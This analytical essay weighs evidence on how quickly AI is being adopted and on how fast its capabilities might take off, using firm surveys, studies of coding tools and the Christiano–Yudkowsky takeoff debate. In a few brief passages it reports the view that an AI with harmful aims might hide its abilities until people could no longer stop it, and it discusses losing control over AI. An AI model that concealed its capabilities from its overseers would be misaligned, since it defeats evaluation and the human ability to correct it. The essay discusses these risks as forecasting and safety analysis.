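Building a reliable product takes longer than one might expect from test scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, which mostly tests knowledge of the law, but practising lawyers also need skills that are much harder to test. Developers also learn slowly when mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero taught itself to play chess in a few hours, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of driving in gradually more realistic conditions.

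Institutions are cautious where errors can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of algorithms to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as the risk that a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite software from the company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a signal that cannot help a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection.

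Even people who are free to use AI have to change their habits before they use it often. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

None of this requires AI to stop improving. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people should not become more sympathetic to their view after a disappointing model or more sceptical of it after a breakthrough. News about what AI can do therefore barely tests their view, so the main evidence is adoption data.

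In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) reaches a similar forecast from the history of diffusion. He notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, though he expects AI to spread faster. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. If growth would otherwise have been 2 per cent, the economy would be about 16 per cent larger after thirty years than without AI, but few people would notice the difference in any one year.

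Cowen argues mainly that people become the bottleneck as AI improves. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs but regulators approved drugs at the same rate, patients would see little benefit. He adds that sectors with slow productivity growth, such as government, tend to grow as a share of the economy, and he expects them to adopt AI slowly. He also points out that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2 per cent a year despite centuries of new technology. He admits that he cannot fully explain this pattern, which makes it hard to say what would break it.

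### Slow adoption as a sign of missing abilities

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls it "cope" to blame slow diffusion for the limited use of AI by firms outside software. He argues that the models lack abilities that most jobs require, above all the ability to learn on the job.

Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation in which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks. Training a model for each one is rarely worthwhile, whereas a new employee learns them from a few corrections.

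This is a threshold model with tasks in place of farms. Suppose an office has 200 small tasks that each take $5,000 of staff time a year. If adapting an AI system to each task costs $8,000 a year, the office will automate none. If a system that learns more easily cuts that cost to $4,000, it pays to automate all 200, even though the cost has only halved. Real tasks vary in value, so adoption would be less abrupt, but a gradual improvement in how easily AI systems learn could still produce a rapid change in use.

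Patel cites the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled and entrepreneurial immigrants join the economy immediately and that AI with the same abilities would too. Patel expects such AI to be even easier to hire than a person, because it could read a company's files in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. An employer who had found one good copy could also add more without the risk of a bad hire.

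The comparison is persuasive for work that a firm could give to a remote employee. Firms already know how to instruct remote employees and check their work, so they would not have to reorganise as thoroughly as factory owners did for electric motors. The comparison is less persuasive where the law or customers require a qualified person. Even highly skilled doctors often have to requalify before they can practise abroad.

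Patel thus accepts the forecaster's premise but not the conclusion. He infers from slow adoption that AI offers most firms only a small advantage today, yet he expects that within a decade or two AI will be able to do nearly all knowledge work. He thinks the effects could be explosive once it matches the best people. He expects the underlying ability to develop gradually. AI's ability to learn on the job, he thinks, may take another five to ten years to reach human level, while rival companies copy each other's advances. Similarly, gradual progress in aircraft led to a sudden transatlantic record.

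### Cautious institutions and eager individuals

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very rapidly, published a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the essay focuses on the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan. The reply cites a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

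Because a chatbot is general-purpose and easy to talk to, people can adopt it without waiting for their employer, sometimes against company policy. Nobody could have done that with the specialised prediction software of the 2010s. The AI Futures Project also thinks that AI companies, the government and the military matter far more than other users. If those three adopt AI quickly, slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent the changes the project expects.

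Narayanan and Kapoor answered that a company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. They cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. This is far below the 76 per cent figure because the results depend heavily on the question and on who answers it. The survey behind the higher figure appears to have covered only doctors who already used chatbots for other purposes.

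They also point out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day. But they acknowledge that use rose sharply in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically. Most users had apparently missed out on a useful tool because they had to select it themselves. This was friction in the strict sense, and a change to the product removed much of it at once. The episode is evidence that people can leave a large advantage unused, but also that such delays can be short.

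### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reported that the share of firms using AI in this survey rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. The share has since risen further. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same data by the consultant Kent Applied, shows 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 and 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. In health care and social assistance, the share rose from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent, so heavily regulated sectors do not necessarily adopt AI late, though much of this use may be office work rather than treatment.

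These numbers cannot be combined with earlier ones into a single series because in November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from the use of AI in producing goods or services to its use in any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, redrew a chart from September 2025 that had appeared to show adoption slowing among large companies. Answers to the new question showed use rising steadily through 2026 in firms of every size. The apparent slowdown therefore did not last, but the change of question makes it impossible to tell whether it was real.

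In Willison's chart, 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49, averaged over the six surveys to October 2026. Most firms are small, so the national percentage of firms using AI understates the share of workers whose employer uses it, much as the share of farms with tractors understated the share of American farm power that came from tractors.

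However, a firm can use AI without integrating it into its main operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports an August survey of 2,473 owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. The share using AI had risen from 56 per cent in 2024 to 86 per cent, but only 18 per cent of users had fully integrated it into their main operations, and 84 per cent of users said it had not changed the size of their workforce. People who sign up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than most owners, so the 86 per cent figure is weak evidence about small firms in general. The 18 per cent figure is more informative, because it shows that full integration was uncommon even among these owners.

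Large companies show a similar gap. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit had stayed at 37 per cent. The unchanged profit figure is consistent with two explanations. Patel could argue that AI is still not worth much to most firms, while Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that firms pay for new software and retraining before they benefit, as in the productivity J-curve.

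### Was revenue four orders of magnitude too low?

Patel's most specific evidence that AI lacks some abilities is revenue. He argues that if AI could do what knowledge workers do, customers would spend trillions of dollars a year on it, because those workers earn tens of trillions in wages. In December 2025, he wrote that AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or too low by a factor of 10,000.

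The gap was large, but less than ten-thousandfold. Sherwood News reported that, according to OpenAI's finance chief, the company's run rate (roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was over $20 billion at the end of 2025. The run rate of its rival Anthropic was about $9 billion. Ten thousand times their combined total of about $29 billion would be $290 trillion, more than twice what the world produces in a year.

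The next table compares the two companies' run rates with illustrative figures of $3 trillion for Patel's "trillions" and $30 trillion for knowledge workers' total wages.

| Date | Combined run rate | Gap to $3 trillion | Gap to $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $29 billion | About 100 times | About 1,000 times |
| July to September 2026, as reported | $135 billion | About 22 times | About 220 times |

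Patel was therefore off by a factor of at least ten when he wrote, and the gap has since narrowed further. The 2026 figures are much less certain than those for 2025. Axios reported in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. A mid-August report had put OpenAI at just over $40 billion, and a rise of nearly $30 billion in under seven weeks is surprising enough to treat with caution. With the lower OpenAI figure, the two companies' total would still be about $105 billion.

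Even the corrected gap does not measure how capable AI is, because revenue is what customers pay, which may be far less than they gain. If several companies sold AI that could do a $100,000 job, competition could push its price down towards the cost of running it, perhaps a few thousand dollars. Patel himself expects competition between AI companies to remain fierce. Low revenue is stronger evidence that AI lacks abilities if firms use little of it even at low prices.

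Revenue also grew several times faster than the share of firms using AI, which rose by less than half between November 2025 and October 2026. Much of the added revenue must have come from existing customers spending more, or from large buyers that each count as one firm in the survey.

### One company's attempt to double its output

Programmers were among the first workers to adopt generative AI on a large scale, and two studies from 2026 show where the gains get held up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes that colleagues check before they become part of the product. It paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so cost and access were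 not obstacles. The study covered 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output hardly changed when the target was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. Developers needed about nine months with the tools to double their output.

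This looks like learning, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor, but AI also improved during those months. He and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by looking for jumps after three major model releases. They found equally large jumps after a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, so the test could not distinguish the effect of better models from the company's general upward trend. Studies of the tractor have the same problem.

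AI's contribution to the doubling is also uncertain. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by 46 per cent. Two other statistical methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, and the 18 per cent estimate was not statistically significant. These two methods may understate a benefit that grows over time. Developers also chose how much to use AI, and busy developers may simply have used it more.

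AI helped much less with old code. Adopting it raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The older projects included a core program that the company first wrote in 2012. Manufacturers similarly gained more from electricity in new buildings than in old ones, although the newer software projects also used more modern programming tools.

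The main burden fell on code reviewers. Total pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had twice as much to check. The company responded by automating reviews. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that people commented on also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent.

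There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, though that measure would miss many defects. Nobody measured what the extra code was worth to customers. Spending on the main tool rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, or from less than $2 to about $19 for each pull request.

The company is a favourable case, because its managers were enthusiastic and its employees already worked with software. Still, it reorganised much of its review process in less than a year, once the volume of new code made the old process impractical. This is evidence against the idea that organisations always take decades to adapt.

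### From writing code to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier. Developers who seemed not to use AI in the week of adoption would have been a poor comparison, because many might have been using it privately.

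The paper distinguishes three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised the number of commits (recorded sets of code changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer, brought the increase to 140 per cent. Autonomous agents, which complete tasks on their own, brought it to 180 per cent. But the gain shrank at each step from commits to a finished product.

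| Measure of output | After adopting all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Lines of code are a poor feature measure, since AI may write more lines than a task needs. Releases are closer to a value measure, but they leave out cost and quality.

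Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25; the figure for tractors and horses was 5.46. With an elasticity this low, a software team cannot replace much of its reviewing and planning with more code, whereas a farmer could replace most horse power with tractor power.

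In a simplified version of their model with a single stage, where code and human work matter equally, output is

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Code, human work and output all start at 1. If human work stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent, and so does an unlimited amount. Doubling both code and human work doubles output.

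A forecaster could not tell from the 26 per cent alone whether AI wrote code ten times or a million times faster than people. Similarly, a forecaster could not have judged a reaper's speed from its value to the small farmer, who would have gained nothing even from an infinitely fast one. A modest rise in releases is therefore good evidence that AI's value to software teams has so far been modest, but weak evidence about the size of the jump in coding speed.

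More of the gains from AI may be lost after software is released. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications has risen since mid-2025 in three of four online marketplaces, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study covers little of the software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't depend on finding customers.

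Results for programmers as a whole are smaller still. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) uses a program trained to recognise AI-generated code in the work of 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI wrote 29 per cent of new functions (short, reusable pieces of code) in the Python language in the United States, and that this raised developers' contributions by only 3.6 per cent. The 3.6 per cent is not directly comparable with the 180 per cent, which describes people who adopted every generation of tools, including agents more capable than those most programmers had used.

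Both sides can cite the human bottleneck as evidence. Cowen predicted that people would limit what AI could achieve, and they did. Patel could answer that people still check the code only because AI cannot yet do so reliably, so the bottleneck reflects another ability that AI lacks. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some programmers see human review as the obstacle to higher productivity, while others insist that people must remain accountable for every change. The software company StrongDM has instructed its AI agents that people must not review code.

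If the obstacle is reliability, better AI will remove it and releases should start to catch up with commits. If the obstacle is accountability, releases will lag until companies, customers and courts decide who is responsible for code that nobody has read.

### How the forecasts have fared

Cowen's prediction of human bottlenecks has held up so far. He made it in February 2025, before most of the growth in coding agents, and both studies found that the work moved to the people who check and release the code. His forecast of an extra half-point of growth is much harder to judge, because booms and recessions change the growth rate by more than that from year to year.

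The data are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that diffusion will take decades, but cover too short a period to confirm it. About a quarter of American firms were using AI four years after ChatGPT appeared, whereas the share of farms with tractors took 20 years to rise from 4 per cent in 1920 to 23 per cent in 1940. But a chatbot subscription costs far less than a tractor, and a firm counts as a user if it has used AI for anything in the past two weeks. If the share kept growing at the past year's pace, half of all firms would use AI by about the end of 2029. That would be fast for a general-purpose technology, but perhaps few of those firms would have reorganised around it.

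Patel expected AI models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without automating all knowledge work. If unconfirmed reports are right, two companies had already passed $100 billion by the autumn of 2026. He also wrote that models were becoming useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. The growth in revenue since then makes that look too pessimistic, but it fits his view that customers will pay quickly for AI that does more for them.

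The AI Futures Project wrote that several adoption figures were the lowest they would ever be. Use has since risen on most measures, but the project's opponents also expected this, so the rise does not favour one view over another.

The timing of the gains is more informative. A better model should raise output soon after it appears if the models' ability is the main limit on AI's usefulness, but should make little difference at first if the main limit is habits and organisation. Demirer and colleagues report that the effects they measured follow the dates of major model launches, and that each generation of tools increased the number of commits. For writing code, at least, the models' limited ability seems to have held users back more than habit did. The much smaller rise in releases suggests that other limits matter more later in the process.

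None of this tests Byrnes's comparison with immigrants, which concerns AI that can learn a whole job as a skilled person does. The coding tools in these studies still needed developers to choose the work and other people to approve much of it. Byrnes and Patel would be wrong about diffusion if firms took ten years to adopt AI that needed neither, but the slow adoption of more limited tools is not evidence that firms would take that long.

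## AI used inside the laboratories that build it

Staff at the company that builds a new AI model can use it before any customer, without waiting for a regulator or negotiating a contract. If the model helps them build its successor, AI could improve very fast while most other firms are still working out how to use an older version. The slow spread of AI through the economy would then be weak evidence about how suddenly its abilities might grow.

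We might still expect the economy to show some sign of what was coming. AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether it would.

### Whether economic growth would give a warning

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, meaning that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, world output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19 per cent a year.

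He reasons that anyone who can build an extraordinary machine could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, which would already have been very useful. He also points out that British output grew smoothly through the Industrial Revolution. He still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

"Slow" is relative here. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a world in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year.

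| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and with a little growth in human output it would fully double before the one-year doubling in year 5. This counts as a slow takeoff on Christiano's definition, even though growth rises from 2 to 100 per cent a year within four years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, total output would rise by only about 12 per cent in the four years before its first one-year doubling.

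This arithmetic assumes that people use AI as soon as it can do the work, which Yudkowsky doubts. He has said seriously that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because governments can delay the cars but a dangerous AI would not need their permission. He also thinks an AI with harmful aims would have reason to hide its abilities until people could no longer stop it. In both cases, growth could remain ordinary until very late.

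Yudkowsky draws the opposite of the usual conclusion from slow diffusion. He argues that slow adoption prevents the gradual economic growth that would otherwise precede a large jump, so the economic change is more abrupt when it comes.

He also expects AI's abilities to jump. His main example is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it left easy improvements unused, whereas AI companies are trying hard to make their models useful and would be unlikely to miss such improvements. The smoother progress during the Blue Riband contest weakly supports this reply.

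Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most deeply about AI that improves AI. Past trends reflect the speed at which people do research, and Yudkowsky sees no reason for them to continue once machines do it. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Christiano answers that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. AI laboratories now have these mediocre systems, so researchers can start measuring how much they help.

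### What GDP leaves out

Christiano's definition relies on gross domestic product (GDP). In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that GDP growth is a poor guide to what matters most, which is when people lose the ability to prevent a disaster caused by AI. He thinks this point of no return could easily come years before growth speeds up.

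Some uses of AI need far less adoption than others. For AI to accelerate the whole economy, firms would have to design new products, build factories and displace established competitors. A political faction might need only one very capable AI adviser, which could be worth having even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. At that price, it would replace hardly any workers. Rival governments might also keep their best systems secret instead of selling them.

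Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still close to its ancient trend. Growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He admits that the parallel is far from perfect and other historical cases might be better.

He also describes two scenarios in which Christiano's test gives a misleading answer. In the first, profitable AI products and small accidents alarm everyone for years, but new technology takes so long to deploy that growth then jumps from 3 to 300 per cent a year. This would count as a fast takeoff under the test, although people had plenty of warning. In the second, a government suddenly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy at once, so output still doubles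 over four years before it doubles in one, and the takeoff would count as slow.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* avoids some of this confusion by distinguishing a capabilities takeoff, the improvement in what AI systems can do, from an impact takeoff, the growth of their effect on the world. The impact takeoff could be slower if, for example, regulators removed obstacles to AI gradually over many decades.

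Economic change could also be faster if more advanced AI spreads with less delay. Suppose a system ready in 2030 takes ten years to spread through the economy, while a much better one ready in 2035 takes five. Both would reach everyone in 2040, so five years of progress would arrive at once. Slow diffusion of today's AI is therefore compatible with a sudden economic change later, even if the technology improves smoothly.

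GDP can also fail to reflect a large jump in AI ability because production needs buildings and machines as well as thought. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited mental work would raise GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same. He calls economic measures lagging indicators, which may not change until long after AI has become dangerous.

For these reasons he prefers to measure the share of mental tasks that AI could "readily" perform, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. AI can readily perform a task if adapting the work to AI would be profitable and organisations could do it within a year by making it a priority, whether or not they actually do. By this standard, the electric motor of 1890 could not readily perform most of the work it later did in factories, because rebuilding them took much longer than a year.

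*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reviews Davidson's work, including his estimate that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. The reviewer compares this to the side of Mount Everest, which is very steep but has no sudden jumps in height.

### Whether invention has to wait for users

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as a normal technology implies that laboratories cannot get far ahead of everyone else. As *Lab vs. Life* explains in an essay on their argument, they think inventors depend on lessons from products already in use. If so, slow deployment slows invention, and is therefore evidence against a sudden jump in what AI can do.

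Engineers are unlikely to foresee some problems with self-driving cars without putting the cars on real streets. For example, Waymo's cars once crowded into a parking lot reserved for idle vehicles and honked at one another in the middle of the night. Other knowledge is hard to obtain because firms keep it secret or never write it down. AI that designs drugs or economic policies will need experiments on people, and societies limit how fast those can proceed.

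But the argument is much weaker in fields where a computer can check the result. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn who won each one. Software can verify a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, and a programmer can run code to see whether it passes a test. Progress in these fields does not have to wait for customers, whereas a car company has to wait for its cars to be driven and a drug company has to wait for patients to recover.

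An AI laboratory can measure whether a new method trains a model with fewer computer chips without involving customers. But finding out whether a new design will still work in the largest models is much more expensive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore expect AI to help more with tasks such as making existing models run efficiently than with designing new kinds of model.

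They distinguish a narrow acceleration from a broad one. In a narrow acceleration, AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at software, games and mathematics, but improves more slowly at what most businesses need. AI might then solve long-standing mathematical problems while messier fields hardly change. A narrow acceleration could also become broad. An AI system trying only to score well on a benchmark might discover how to learn on the job from very few examples, which is the ability that Patel thinks most firms are waiting for.

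Slow adoption can also hold back invention by reducing the money available for chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that even minor obstacles to deploying models would slow the growth of revenue, and hence of computing power. Outside investment weakens this effect because it funds much of AI laboratories' spending. Slow adoption would have to last long enough to discourage investors, which would take more than a year or two.

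### How quickly laboratories adopted their own tools

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the use of AI to build AI. Its *When AI builds itself* describes how staff at first wrote code themselves, then copied short snippets from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and then began to use agents that could edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote less than 5 per cent of the company's code before the preview release of the agent Claude Code in February 2025. By May 2026 the share was over 80 per cent, a gain similar to the one that tractors took thirty years to make in their share of American farm power.

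Anthropic also rates Claude's involvement in its AI research and development on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at this level rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of the work reached level 5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

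OpenAI's researchers have also adopted AI agents quickly. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in July and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last increase began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a better model roughly quadrupled spending within weeks, which suggests that researchers' habits did little to slow adoption.

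We should be careful with all these numbers because they come from companies describing their own products. Anthropic estimated Claude's share of the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The share of code written by AI also does not measure how much that code matters.

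An AI laboratory's fast adoption of its own models is weaker evidence of their value than fast adoption of tractors by farmers would have been. A farmer who bought a tractor risked his own savings on a machine that had to pay for itself. AI laboratories get their models at cost, want to test them on real work, and benefit if investors believe in them. Their staff may therefore use AI heavily before it speeds up research very much.

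METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested six AI models on a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In that competition, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each 1 per cent gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. The models tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000. At the human rate, that sum would have paid for a gain of about 4 per cent, but the models made only small contributions. However, people had already found the easier improvements, and METR published the test in July, before GPT-6 Astra came out.

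Human code review also limits the gains from AI inside Anthropic, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic sees this as an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

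Almost any useful AI will speed up AI research a little. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it does so enough to cause a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if laboratories hire nobody and buy no more chips. This requires

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to put many test results on one scale. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the last term at 6.5 from the past relationship between computing power and the index, so tripling efficiency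 adds about seven points to the index.

The condition is met if each additional point raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent (1 divided by 6.5). Seven points would then roughly triple research effort, which is enough to triple efficiency again and start another round. At 9 per cent a point, effort would rise by only about 85 per cent, so each round would be weaker than the last.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives a rough estimate of about 9 per cent a point for the actual figure. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

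Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, so the true gain may be well below 9 per cent a point. If productivity only doubled, the gain would be about 4 per cent a point. But these are averages over 16 points, and the rate may have risen recently. If the entire fourfold gain came during the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. The survey does not show when the gain came, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow as models improve.

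Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This fits the estimate that feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, but does not rule out a smaller speed-up.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes of equal cost and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut the cost of that process to zero, efficiency would only double. Research could also run short of data or of chips for experiments, and experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose". They do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

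Outsiders also cannot tell from the pace of AI progress whether AI's contribution to its own development has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. The resulting ratio is similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. Small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next if the ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The ratio could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, just as an epidemic can start with very few cases. Progress could also be rapid while the ratio was below 1, for example because companies were spending much more on chips.

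### Measuring capability directly

Historians use the spread of the cotton gin to judge its value partly because nobody recorded its costs well. Researchers can test a new AI model within days of its release, so forecasters rely much less on the number of users to guess what it can do. The test results still depend on which measure the researchers choose.

Scores on a single test can jump. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with different supporting software, which included features that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage long tasks.

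The Epoch Capabilities Index has been much steadier. Epoch AI estimates that the index has recently grown by 14 to 15 points a year. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. By AI Impacts' method, GPT-6 Astra was at most a couple of months ahead of the trend, far short of the ten years required for a discontinuity. Epoch AI found that growth sped up by about 90 per cent after April 2024, but that was a change in the rate of progress rather than a jump in its level.

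The index can rise steadily while scores on a single test jump. Suppose all the puzzles in a test require between 160 and 166 points of ability on the index. A model at 159 would solve none. If the index rose 15 points a year, later models would pass 166 in less than six months and solve them all. The transatlantic speed record jumped in 1919 for a similar reason. ARC-AGI-3 is too new to have an earlier trend, so we cannot say how many years of progress the jump in its scores represents.

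Yudkowsky could object that smoothness on an index proves little, because nobody knows how much capability a point represents. The summary of his debate with Christiano gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Researchers publish a minor paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society is transformed the year it goes from 66 to 200. This growth would look smooth on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues similarly assume that each added point on the index multiplies capability by a constant factor.

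Direct tests also cannot measure models that a laboratory has not let outsiders examine, and they would fail if an AI hid its abilities, as Yudkowsky fears. But they are much better evidence of a jump in capability than adoption is. Nobody could have worked out from the share of American firms using AI that the best score on ARC-AGI-3 had risen more than a hundredfold, or that the Epoch index had stayed close to its trend.

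## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table sets the eight cases side by side. The last column counts only jumps of more than ten years.

| Case | Advantage at introduction | For whom | How long the old method lasted | Main cause of its persistence | Discontinuity established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw gin | Two to three times a foot gin's output, more against hand cleaning | Upland cotton growers | About 70 years, to the last foot gins | Saws tore long fibres | Moderate and uncertain, in output per worker |
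| Atlantic cable and aircraft | Short messages about 50 times faster, crossings four times | Merchants with urgent news; at first no paying passengers | Ships carried most passengers for 39 years after the first flight | Price, capacity and comfort | Yes, in speed only |
| Tractor | Small | Mainly large grain farms | Almost a third of farms had horses or mules in 1959 | Crude early tractors and low wages | No |
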